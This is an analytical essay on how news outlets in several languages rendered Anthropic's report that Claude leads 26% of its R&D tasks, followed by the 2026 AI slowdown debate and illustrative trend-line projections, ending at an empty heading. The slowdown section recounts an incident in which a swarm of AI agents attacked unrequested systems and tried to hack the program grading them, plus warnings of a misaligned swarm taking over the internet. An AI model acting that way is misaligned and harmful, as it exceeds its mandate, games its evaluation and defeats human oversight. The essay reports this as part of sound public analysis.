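Vanguardia, in northern Mexico, moved the phrase "by itself" up into its headline, *Claude ya hace por sí solo una cuarta parte del trabajo* (2026) ("Claude already does by itself a quarter of the work"). The page's summary credits no agency, but its phone notification text begins with EFE's first sentence, word for word. A subscriber who saw only the alert would have read "by itself" twice and nothing about supervision. Yet Vanguardia used its entire summary for the correction that Claude still works under human supervision, gets general instructions, and does not develop new models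 completely autonomously. Most people would probably read the headline and the summary as contradicting each other.

A Colombian article shows a weaker trace of the agency's wording. *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo de desarrollo* (Ramirez, 2026), published on the site HSB Noticias, has nearly the same headline as ABC Color had used that morning. In the opening, however, Ramirez writes that Claude "participa directamente" ("takes part directly") in approximately 26% of the tasks. The headline is defensible, but the opening understates Claude's role, because Claude takes part in far more than 26% of the tasks.

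EFE's "por sí solo" appeared in at least two Mexican newspapers and a Paraguayan one in under 24 hours. The phrase "ya realiza el 26%" appeared in Paraguay, Colombia and Argentina, though the Argentine site that used it also had other information.

### "Takes part", "leads" and "helps"

That site was iProfesional, a business outlet in Buenos Aires, which gave one article three titles. The headline on the page was about Anthropic measuring how much work Claude does. The browser tab and the preview for X used the title *Claude participa en el 26% del desarrollo de nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) ("Claude takes part in 26% of the development of new AI models"). The preview for Facebook used the phrase "ya realiza el 26% de las tareas" ("already carries out 26% of the tasks"). Readers could therefore have formed different ideas of Claude's role depending on which social network they used.

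"Participa" ("participates") is the worst of the three descriptions of the 26%, because it implies that Claude has no part in the other 74%. That contradicts the line under the headline, where Claude "interviene" ("is involved") in more than 90% of the work and reaches AL4 in 26%.

iProfesional was unusual in naming the level at all. But it goes on to call AL4 "el nivel más alto de autonomía medido por la empresa" ("the highest level of autonomy measured by the company"). That is true if "measured" means "found", as Anthropic found nothing at AL5. A reader who doesn't know that AL5 exists will more likely conclude that Claude has reached the top of the scale. The article also describes the scale as Anthropic's own, when Epoch AI developed it.

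Another Argentine site, Cultura Geek, translated both verbs literally and accurately. In *Claude ya lidera el 26% del desarrollo de IA en Anthropic* ("Claude already leads 26% of AI development at Anthropic"), Iglesias (2026) writes that Claude "lidera" 26% of the tasks and "participa" in more than 90%, which makes it clear that the larger share includes the smaller. She adds that in February the share Claude led "no llegaba ni al 1%" ("didn't even reach 1%"), which is more exact than the zero in EFE and the AP. But the technical term "lidera" can still mislead readers, because neither the headline nor the introduction explains what leading means or mentions a supervisor. The page description also says the article will explain why "una IA que desarrolla IA" ("an AI that develops AI") is a cause for concern.

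Newspapers that took the story from the AP reported something quite different. The Peruvian business daily Gestión ran the agency's Spanish version under the headline *Anthropic dice que su modelo Claude ayuda a crear su propia próxima versión* (2026) ("Anthropic says its model Claude helps to create its own next version"). "Ayuda a crear" literally and correctly translates "is helping to build". Gestión repeats the verb in its summary, where it describes Claude as "helping the company" to develop the next version.

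On the same day, Spanish-speaking readers could read in one newspaper that Claude was helping and in another that it was working by itself. The differences came from the agency copy each newspaper used, not from the newsrooms in Lima or Saltillo, and few readers compare agencies.

RT en Español, the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster, also relied on the AP. The headline of *La popular IA de Anthropic ya no solo aprende* (2026) continues "ahora ayuda a crear a su próximo sucesor" ("now it helps to create its next successor"), which keeps the AP's modest verb but replaces "version" with "successor". The subheading mentions human supervision, and the article defines "lidera" as the AP does.

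RT en Español linked to the Reuters story that KSL had carried in English, and combined the two accounts. It reported that Claude led none of the work in February and about 1% in March. It also improved on the AP by stating that the system has not reached recursive self-improvement and linking to Anthropic's page on the subject.

### A Brazilian explanation of the term

The fullest explanation in any of these languages appeared on 28 September, eleven days after Anthropic's post, in Batista (2026), *Claude já lidera 26% da pesquisa de IA da Anthropic* ("Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research"), an article for the Brazilian site BIT magazine. Batista puts "lidera" in quotation marks, as Campbell's Engadget headline did with "leads", and immediately adds that the 26% figure "não significa autonomia total" ("does not mean total autonomy"). Engadget's headline and summary do not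 include that caveat.

Batista then sets out the scale from AL0 to AL5, gives the wider share correctly as AL3 *or higher*, and warns that 30,000 agents are not 30,000 virtual employees. He also reports that Anthropic used its own models to help assign the levels, which the AP and Reuters had omitted. He adds that nobody can compare the percentage directly with OpenAI's or Google's, because laboratories have no common method.

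The article's headline and summary, the parts that most people see, each have a small fault. The headline uses "pesquisa" (research), which leaves out development and with it much of the routine engineering that Claude is best at. The summary ends with "métricas ainda dependem de supervisão humana" ("metrics still depend on human supervision"), but people supervise the work rather than the metrics, which a Claude judge produced, as the body of the article more or less explains.

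### Turkish verbs for leading and running

All three Turkish reports translated "leads" with "liderlik etmek", a close equivalent built on a word borrowed from English, but two paired it with another verb that changes the meaning.

The news portal Haberler used the borrowed verb in its headline, *Anthropic'e göre, şirketin AR-GE çalışmalarının yüzde 26'sına yapay zeka Claude liderlik ediyor* (2026) ("According to Anthropic, the AI Claude leads 26% of the company's R&D work"). Its summary says Claude has begun "yürütmeye" ("to carry out") more than a quarter of the work. The verb literally means "to make something walk", and Turkish speakers use it for conducting an investigation or running a project, so it covers both doing the work and being in charge of it. That makes it a reasonable fit for AL4. "Has begun" also suits a share that had been close to zero six months earlier.

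Haberler publishes a lot of agency copy, but it is unclear where this text came from. The article's summary ends with "bildirildi" ("it was reported"), an impersonal form that doesn't identify a source. The headline, however, begins by attributing the claim to Anthropic.

CHIP Online, the Turkish edition of a German computer magazine, went much further in the headline of *Claude artık Claude'u geliştiriyor* (2026) ("Claude now develops Claude"). The headline has no people in it and no word for helping. "Artık" means roughly "now, as it did not before". "Geliştirmek" means both to develop and to improve, so a Turkish reader can also take the headline as "Claude now improves Claude", which is nearly a definition of self-improvement.

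The second half of the headline narrows the claim to Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research. The summary replaces "leads" with "yönettiğini", from a verb meaning to manage or direct. Of the Turkish verbs, this one is furthest in meaning from AL4, because managing research usually includes deciding what to research. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions a supervisor. Anthropic's own phrase about AI systems building "the next version of themselves" partly justifies the first half of CHIP Online's headline.

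Not every Turkish headline was dramatic. The headline of Kalaycı (2026), *Claude'un AR-GE'deki Rolü Artıyor* ("Claude's role in R&D is growing"), published on the site Haber Aktüel, contains no number or verb of control. The article reports in its second sentence that Claude works fully autonomously in none of the R&D. In its third, it correctly describes more than 90% of the work as at a level where Claude collaborates *or* leads, which neither the AP nor Reuters reported correctly.

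Kalaycı makes one mistake in the opening, writing that Claude's "katkı" ("contribution") was almost zero in February, when only the share it *led* was that small. Kalaycı also leaves out supervision in the strict sense, but does write that the 30,000 agents work together with human researchers.

### One sentence in Serbian and Ukrainian

This comparison includes no Romanian report. A Romanian translator would have faced much the same choice, since the obvious verb, "a conduce", can mean leading a team, running a company or driving a car. Reports from two of Romania's neighbours, Serbia and Ukraine, are a better test than any single report because they appear to be translations of the same English article.

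The Serbian version, on the aggregator Naslovi.net, is *Claude pokreće više od četvrtine Anthropicovog razvoja veštačke inteligencije* (2026) ("Claude drives more than a quarter of Anthropic's AI development"). The Ukrainian version, by Sizov (2026) for the site InternetUA, is *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* ("Anthropic asserts that Claude manages 26% of its research and development"). Both mention more than a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development first, then "its chatbot Claude", and call the figure the clearest sign yet that AI could speed up the development of future models. The Ukrainian page takes its picture from Bloomberg's image server and links Anthropic's name to Bloomberg's company page, so the original was very probably a Bloomberg story.

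The differences between the two versions must come mostly from translation. In the first sentence, the Serbian version says Claude "pokreće" (drives, or sets in motion) the work, while the Ukrainian says the work "здійснюється" ("is carried out") by Claude. For "leads", the Serbian has "predvodi", as in walking at the head of a group, and the Ukrainian has "керує", which is used for managing a department or steering a car. Both keep the quotation marks around the word in the body text, but Sizov's headline drops them, so it reads as a plain statement that Claude manages a quarter of the company's research.

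The share given for the beginning of the year also differs. It is "effectively zero" in Ukrainian and "practically negligible" in Serbian. The Serbian wording is closer to Anthropic's figure of under 1%, perhaps by accident.

### "Completely by itself"

The strongest wording appeared on the Russian technology site iXBT on 19 September, in *Claude создаёт своего преемника* ("Claude is creating its successor"), by a writer using the name Darth Sahara (2026). The headline goes on to say that the AI "ведёт полностью сам" ("conducts completely by itself") 26% of the work on Anthropic's next model.

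The verb is again reasonable, since "ведёт" can mean leads or conducts, much like the Turkish "yürütmek". But the headline's "полностью" ("completely") contradicts the article, in which Claude works from a high-level prompt "под надзором инженеров" ("under the supervision of engineers") and has no fully autonomous mode. Darth Sahara also explains that nobody has achieved recursive self-improvement and that it isn't inevitable. The full article would leave readers better informed than most AP readers, although its headline is among the most misleading.

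The Russian text contains one real translation error further down. Anthropic's June figure was eight times as much code merged per day as in 2024, but the Russian gives eight times more code in a quarter "чем за период 2021–2025 годов" ("than over the period 2021–2025"). Read literally, this would mean an engineer now produces eight times as much code in three months as in those five years together, a 160-fold increase in pace.

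### Translation errors and inherited errors

The table gives the verb each outlet put in its headline, where it told readers about human supervision, and what it drew on.

| Report | Verb in the headline | Human supervision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Universal, Mexico | "does" | Line under the headline; third paragraph | EFE |
| ABC Color, Paraguay | "carries out" | Not in headline or summary | EFE |
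| Vanguardia, Mexico | "does by itself" | Summary | Text matches EFE |
| Ramirez, Colombia | "carries out" | Not in headline or opening | Headline close to EFE's |
| iProfesional, Argentina | "takes part" or "carries out", by title | Not in headlines or opening | Figures match Anthropic's |
| Iglesias, Argentina | "leads" | Not in headline or introduction | Figures match Anthropic's |
| Gestión, Peru | "helps to create" | Not in headline or summary | AP |
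| RT en Español | "helps to create" | Line under the headline; second paragraph | AP and Reuters |
| Batista, Brazil | "leads" | Summary and text | Anthropic |
| Haberler, Turkey | "leads" | Not in headline or summary | Unclear |
| CHIP Online, Turkey | "develops" and "leads" | Not in headline or summary | Credits Anthropic |
| Kalaycı, Turkey | None for the 26% | Absent, but "not fully autonomous" in second sentence | Credits a company statement |
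| Darth Sahara, Russia | "conducts completely by itself" | Text | Credits Anthropic; figures match the AP's |
| Naslovi.net, Serbia | "drives" | Not in headline or opening | Apparently Bloomberg |
| Sizov, Ukraine | "manages" | Absent from the account of the 26% | Apparently Bloomberg |

The wording of the wider figure helps to show where a report's information came from. iProfesional, Iglesias, Batista and Kalaycı give it as *over* 90%, as Anthropic's post does. EFE, RT, iXBT and the Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's story give it as *about* 90%, as the AP does. The AP also explained that share as work under human direction, as if it did not include the 26%, and RT and iXBT repeated this mistake rather than introducing it in translation. iXBT made the error plainer by writing "ещё примерно 90%" ("another 90% or so").

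The reporters in Washington and New York may not have caused all of it either. EFE attributes its numbers to data that Anthropic gave to "medios locales" ("local media"), presumably American outlets, since the story was filed from Washington. If Anthropic gave reporters rounded figures before or alongside the post, that would explain why separate newsrooms all reported "about 90%", but not why some of them treated the 90% as a separate share.

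"By itself" and "completely by itself" have a different origin. Nothing in the English coverage of the 26% corresponds to them, and nobody with working English would mistake "leads" for "does alone". EFE, Vanguardia and iXBT evidently understood the supervision, since they all reported it correctly elsewhere on the same page. Somebody in each newsroom, or at the agency, chose the stronger phrase for the place where most people would see it.

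## How the figure was tied to calls for an AI slowdown

Several of the reports that described Claude building its successor also mentioned that Amodei had called for a slowdown five days earlier. This tied the 26% figure to a debate that had been running since July, and many readers will have judged the figure by that debate without knowing the scale behind it.

### From July to 13 September

Anthropic calls a coordinated slowdown in developing the most capable models "pacing the frontier", a phrase that was first the title of a statement by employees of AI companies. Stan (2026) reported the statement on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. It adds that competition discourages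 each company and country from slowing down alone.

They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would require. The Decoder noted that they want the ability to slow development, not a stop or a pause. CNN's wire story, which ABC7 Los Angeles ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), did not make that distinction.

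Amodei and Jack Clark, who set the direction of the research behind the 26% figure, both signed the statement. The September post can therefore be read as an attempt to supply one of the tools Clark had asked for in July. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told reporters on 29 July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

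On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

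*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's argument in more detail. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was "correct". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

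*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on Saturday 12 September, gives two reasons why Amodei changed his mind about the pace of development. One is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

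He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

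Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Amodei also writes that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

The essay also makes it harder to say who misused the term "recursive self-improvement". Amodei applies it to AI's growing part in building AI, and writes that it is "starting to happen" at Anthropic and elsewhere. It had not started under the definition Anthropic published in June, which requires full autonomy. EFE's loose definition and The News International's reference to an existing ability were wrong by the June definition, but both were close to the chief executive's usage. In November, Amodei wrote of preventing "*full* recursive self-improvement",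 which restores the distinction between full autonomy and a growing role for AI.

Altman agreed on the day the essay appeared, writing that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Elon Musk, who also runs a competing AI developer, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

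President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown on 13 September, during a visit to his golf resort in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins".

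### The link Anthropic made

Reporters could find a connection between the 26% figure and the slowdown in Anthropic's own 17 September post. In the introduction, Anthropic wrote that the public needs to know more at a time when the world is considering a slowdown, and it linked to Amodei's essay. Anthropic also repeated its plan to bring in outside evaluators, which is the first step of Amodei's proposal.

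Anthropic wrote that models speeding up their own development could become harder to understand or control, and that publishing the figures would give society "an opportunity to decide how to use this information". It did not argue that the 26% showed a slowdown was necessary. It left that conclusion to readers, though the link led to one its chief executive had already reached.

### Where the reports put the slowdown

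Wheatley writes in his first sentence that Anthropic has shared three metrics "that should be measured to enable" a slowdown, and then describes them as fleshing out Amodei's plan. This follows Anthropic's framing closely, but "enable" is too strong. Metrics can help companies check that others are keeping an agreement, but the agreement has to exist first, and the president had just rejected the idea.

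In the Washington Post, Waldvogel mentions the calls for a slowdown in the second paragraph, together with Trump's criticism, between the 26% figure and Amodei's warning about AI that improves itself without people. She never writes that the figure is a reason to slow down, but the order of the paragraphs strongly suggests it.

The Associated Press story, which ABC News and many other outlets carried, first mentions the calls for a slowdown in its fourth paragraph. It says the announcement "came as" leading figures were calling for one, which describes only the timing. The last paragraph returns to the subject and names Amodei, Altman, Musk and Trump. There the AP credits the researcher who resigned with having "kicked off much of the recent dialogue". That is fair for September, but a reader could easily conclude that the idea began with one alarmed employee, when more than a thousand had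 signed a statement in July.

The News International, a Pakistani newspaper that rewrote the AP's story, moved the slowdown up to the subheading, below a headline about Claude helping to build its successor: "The announcement came as Dario Amodei called for slowing down AI development". Anyone who read only those two lines learned that a company was building the thing it warned about, but not how large Claude's role was or that people supervise it. The article also replaces Coxon with "Anthropic's researchers" and describes their "chilling warnings" as adding urgency. The plural is defensible because of Hubinger's reply. The article improves on the AP's by naming two of the "other tech leaders" who opposed a slowdown, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

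Journalists use "came as" and "comes after" to link events that seem related when they can't, or don't want to, say how. On 12 September, Brewster (2026) had linked the call for a slowdown to a different disclosure in the same way, writing in *'Dario is right'* that it came "just days after" Anthropic revealed that people were using Claude to try to make bioweapons, spy on Ukraine and scam users of dating apps. Within a week, readers had seen the same proposal next to two quite different sets of facts about Claude, either of which could look like the reason for it.

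### Timing, evidence and monitoring

Anthropic did publish the figure during a debate about slowing down AI. The essay is unlikely to have prompted the measurement, because sorting and rating July's tasks would have been hard to do in five days, but the debate may well have influenced when and how Anthropic published the result. These reports could also lead readers to believe that the figure is evidence for slowing down or a tool for monitoring a slowdown, and neither claim is straightforwardly true.

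The 26% figure supports one step of Amodei's argument for a slowdown. He argues that AI does more and more of the work of building AI, that this makes capabilities grow faster, and that they are growing faster than people's ability to control them. The index is evidence of how much of the work AI does, but it does not measure speed. If engineers hand a quarter of their tasks to Claude but still wait weeks for each training run to finish, the index rises a great deal and the next model arrives at about the usual time. The index is even weaker evidence about control, for which Anthropic's numbers on blocked actions and human review are more relevant. Most of the short news reports omitted those numbers or mentioned them only briefly.

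The index would also be a poor measure of whether an agreed slowdown was happening. If Anthropic trained half as many models a year but changed nothing else about how it worked, Claude would still lead the same kinds of tasks and the index would stay at 26%. If Anthropic instead kept up its pace but told engineers to direct Claude more closely, the index would fall without any slowdown.

The figure would fit better into a scheme like the one that IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes, which treats pacing as a conditional rule. Somebody first specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crosses the threshold then faces incentives to move resources to something else, such as putting existing AI to wider use. Such a rule needs a measure of automation, but the threshold would have to sit on a boundary that raters can agree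 on, and Anthropic's staff often disagreed about where "collaborates" ends and "leads" begins. A company close to the limit would also have a motive to prefer a strict judge, one that rated doubtful cases as collaboration, and at present the company being measured supplies the judge.

Later proposals from the labs used a different measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.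 Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code, among other things. It would therefore leave out much of what allows Claude to lead an engineering task, whereas the R&D Automation Index would include it.

### Disclosure, regulation, promotion or a race

Commentators disagreed about why Anthropic was making these statements and what should follow, but almost none of them were discussing the 26% figure. Coxon, Altman, Musk and Trump had all spoken before it came out. Dave Karpf, the sharpest critic of Anthropic's motives, published on the morning of 17 September, hours before the first American report. Their arguments are about Amodei's essay or the company in general, and whether they also apply to the figure has to be judged case by case.

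The argument that the disclosure served the public interest applies well here too. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, calls for AI companies to reveal how much of their research they automate, how they manage the risks, and what incidents result. Anthropic's post covers automation in some detail and the other two topics in part. It also includes figures that don't obviously flatter the company, such as the 6% of its research compute that went to safety. The public knew more on 18 September than it had on the 16th, although Anthropic chose what to count and which week to survey, which is a good reason to want outside checks.

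People who wanted regulation could use the same facts to support very different laws. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Huamani reports. Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A figure of zero at the fully autonomous level is some comfort under Amodei's law, which is meant to keep it there, but would matter much less to Sanders, who wants development to stop well before that level.

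Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that every proposal in Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a $30 trillion potential market. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that some of Trump's allies called the executives' concerns overblown or self-serving.

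This suspicion could easily extend to the 26% figure. "Claude leads a quarter of the research at one of the world's best AI labs" would make a good advertisement, and customers who read a warning that the product is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable. But an advertiser would probably have left out the 20,000 or so blocked actions in August and the statement that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. The post could have helped sell Claude even if Anthropic didn't write it for that purpose.

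Karpf's better argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay will end up applying for jobs there, and he says evaluators whom the industry pays well won't be independent. His comparison is Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. The argument also applies to the index, because Anthropic expects the same evaluators to monitor it.

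Karpf is less fair when he calls the plan self-regulation. In his September essay, Amodei calls on governments to require other companies to let evaluators in, and in his November essay he includes this requirement in a proposed law. But Karpf's narrower complaint still holds. Amodei tends to propose rules that Anthropic already follows, which burden it less than they burden its rivals.

The 26% could be a reason to speed up for anyone who accepts Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". If AI helps to build better AI, a small lead can grow into a large one, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that the leaders may soon be hard to catch. Amodei holds a milder version of this belief, since he wants pacing to preserve America's lead. Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would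 be better off if everyone slowed down. Publishing automation figures could ease the race by showing a lab that its rivals are no further along, or intensify it by alarming a lab that had fallen behind. Anthropic urged other developers to publish theirs, but until they do, its figure mostly shows competitors how fast Anthropic is moving.

### Warning about it while building it

Anthropic can be criticized for warning about self-improving AI while continuing to build it. In November, the Associated Press connected the two in the first sentence of a story about METR's review of the company. The story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier "amid the CEO's calls to slow down". Amodei had made his call partway through the period METR examined.

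Anthropic had replied briefly in its September post that it expected the numbers to change under coordinated pacing. By this account, the figures describe a company in a race, which would behave differently if the others agreed to slow down too. Someone can believe without contradiction that a race is dangerous and that dropping out alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Stanciuc, writing about Coxon and Hubinger, calls the situation a trap and says it does not expose hypocrisy.

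The reply is also very hard to test. Anthropic's sentence doesn't specify which way the numbers would move or by how much, and nobody can check it unless the coordination happens. It would have been more convincing with a commitment, such as a cap on Claude's share of the work if OpenAI and Google accepted the same cap.

Competitive pressure constrains the leading company less than those behind it, because the leader can slow down somewhat before anyone overtakes it. Karpf describes Anthropic as the company winning the race. Amodei concedes part of this in November, when he writes that leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. None of this addresses Coxon's other complaint, that private companies should not be making the decision.

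Few readers of the September coverage saw Anthropic's reply. IT之家 reported in its fourth paragraph that Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown and that the numbers would probably change if one took place. The AP and The News International mentioned his call but not how Anthropic expected a slowdown to affect the figures, so their readers saw the apparent contradiction without the company's explanation.

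## The Wall Street Journal's October 2026 charts and what a trend line can show

Most readers in September saw the 26% as a single figure, but the same reports also gave a February value of between 0% and 1%. Two values are enough to draw a line, and within weeks people were extending one to dates in 2027 and 2028. The contents of the Wall Street Journal's October 2026 charts remain unconfirmed, so the calculations below use only the percentages that Anthropic and the September reports gave.

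### From a number to a slope

A reporter can define "leads" in an article, but on a chart the word is only an axis label, and the reader looks at the slope. Human supervision doesn't appear on the chart because it didn't change. People supervised Claude's work in both February and August.

The range of the vertical axis also affects how readers interpret a chart, even when the data are plotted accurately. If the axis stops at 30%, the August point sits near the top and the job looks almost finished. If it runs to 100%, the point sits about a quarter of the way up, and the empty space above it can lead readers to expect the line to keep rising.

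Adding a second line, most obviously the share of merged code that Claude wrote, changes the impression again. That share had climbed from low single digits to more than 80% by May 2026. Side by side, the two series look like the same process happening twice, about a year apart. They may be, but writing code is one activity, while the index covers hundreds of kinds of task, and the chart would show the resemblance without explaining it.

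Anthropic encourages a dramatic reading in its introduction to the figures, where it describes AI systems as "becoming exponentially more powerful". The phrase describes what the models can do, but a share of tasks can't grow exponentially for long. The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, doubling roughly every five and a half weeks. At that rate it would pass 100% before the middle of November 2026.

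### The straight line to February 2028

A widely shared post on X drew a straight line from 0% in February 2026 to 26% in August and extended it to 100% around February 2028.

A rise of 26 points in six months is about 4.3 points a month. At that rate, the 74 points left in August would take about 17 months, so the line would reach 100% in January or February 2028, depending on where in August the count starts. It would reach 90% after 64 points, or about 15 months, in November 2027.

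Nothing about the work suggests that the share should rise by the same number of percentage points every month. People draw a straight line by default when they have only two data points. The usual alternative for a share that starts near zero and can't exceed 100% is an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again near the top. The spread of a new technology often follows this pattern. It's easy to imagine Claude's role doing the same, with few tasks within its reach at first, then many similar ones coming within reach together, and the hard ones left until last.

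This is an illustration, not a forecast. A logistic curve is easiest to work with using odds, the share that Claude leads divided by the share that it doesn't, because the odds grow by the same factor every month.

- At 1%, the odds are 1/99, or 0.0101.
- At 26%, they are 26/74, or 0.351, which is about 35 times as high.
- Growth of 35 times in six months means multiplying by about 1.81 each month.
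- At 90%, the odds are 90/10, or 9, which is about 25.6 times the August value.
- Multiplying by 1.81 a month takes about 5.5 months to produce a factor of 25.6.

So the S-curve reaches 90% around the end of January 2027, more than nine months before the straight line does, from practically the same two numbers. (The comparison uses 90% because a logistic curve gets ever closer to 100% without arriving.)

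The S-curve is also very sensitive to the February value. If Claude led 0.5% of the work that month instead of 1%, the odds started at 1/199, grew about 70-fold in six months, and doubled every month. The curve then reaches 90% in about 4.6 months. With a starting value of 0.1%, it takes 3.3 months. A starting value of zero gives no curve, because multiplying zero always gives zero. The straight line is much less sensitive to its starting value. Moving that value from 0% to 1% delays 90% by less than three weeks.

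According to the AP story, Claude led none of the work in February, while Lü's article puts the share at less than 1%. This small discrepancy matters when fitting an S-curve, because changing the February share from 1% to 0.1% moves the result by two months. A rater could cause that change by reclassifying a handful of tasks.

### Curves that fit the same points

The Reuters story adds a third value, 1% in March. That value lies almost exactly on the S-curve that starts at 0.5%, but well below the line in the X post, which rises 4.3 points a month from zero and would have been above 4% by then.

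That is weak evidence against the straight line because it depends on a single rounded number. A straight line that starts in March instead rises 5 points a month and reaches 90% in September 2027. More importantly, the March value only tests how well a curve fits the past. The table compares the line and the two S-curves with a fourth curve that starts at 0.5% and levels off at 50%. All four pass through 26% in August 2026.

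| Illustrative curve | March 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 0% | 4% | 39% | 52% | 78% | November 2027 |
| S-curve from 1% | 2% | 67% | 92% | over 99% | End of January 2027 |
| S-curve from 0.5% | 1% | 75% | 96% | over 99% | Early January 2027 |
| S-curve from 0.5%, levelling off at 50% | 1% | 46% | just under 50% | 50% | Never |

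The curves in the last two rows are never more than two percentage points apart between February and August 2026, so even exact monthly values would barely distinguish them. The values aren't exact, since they depend on a Claude judge's ratings. By February 2027, one curve is at 96% and the other remains below 50%. The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where it will level off.

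The 50% figure is arbitrary, but a ceiling of some kind might exist. Part of the work is deciding what to aim at, which Favaro and Clark still counted as a human strength in June. Staff may also prefer to direct certain tasks closely even when Claude could lead them, because a mistake would be expensive. However, the share of code that Claude writes shows no sign of having levelled off early. If the odds of Claude leading grew at about the same rate as the odds of it writing code did, the share it leads would rise from 26% to 90% in roughly ten months, which is between the estimates from the S-curves and the straight line.

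The true path may also be uneven, because a new model can make a whole class of tasks feasible in a week. The share would then jump and stay flat until the next model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in the data on Claude models' capabilities. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models on the chart, one could argue for a single step up when the Mythos model arrived and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are added. Those extra points came from inside the company, and outsiders couldn't have guessed them from the public series.

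More values of the index should follow. According to Reuters, Anthropic will publish its measures regularly and has encouraged other developers to use a public method so that the numbers can be compared over time. A value for November 2026 would be much more useful than another for the spring, because the curves have separated by then. A reading near 70% would rule out the straight line, but one in the low 40s would be less informative because it would fit both a steady climb and a curve about to flatten.

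### One company, one basket and six months

Even a well-fitted curve would have a narrow scope, because the index covers only one company and its tasks from July 2026. That company sells coding agents and has good reason to use them heavily. A line extended to 2028 would estimate how much of the July 2026 work Claude might lead by then, when the company's staff will probably be doing other things.

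Errors in the ratings also affect the projections. If a stricter judge had put the August share at 20% instead of 26%, the straight line from zero would rise 3.3 points a month and take 21 months to reach 90%, six months longer than before. The S-curve from 1% would take 6.7 months instead of 5.5, a difference of about five weeks. Given Anthropic's agreement rates, a six-point disagreement is entirely possible.

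Every extrapolation also assumes that Anthropic carries on as it did between February and August, with no coordinated slowdown.

### Dates that other people got

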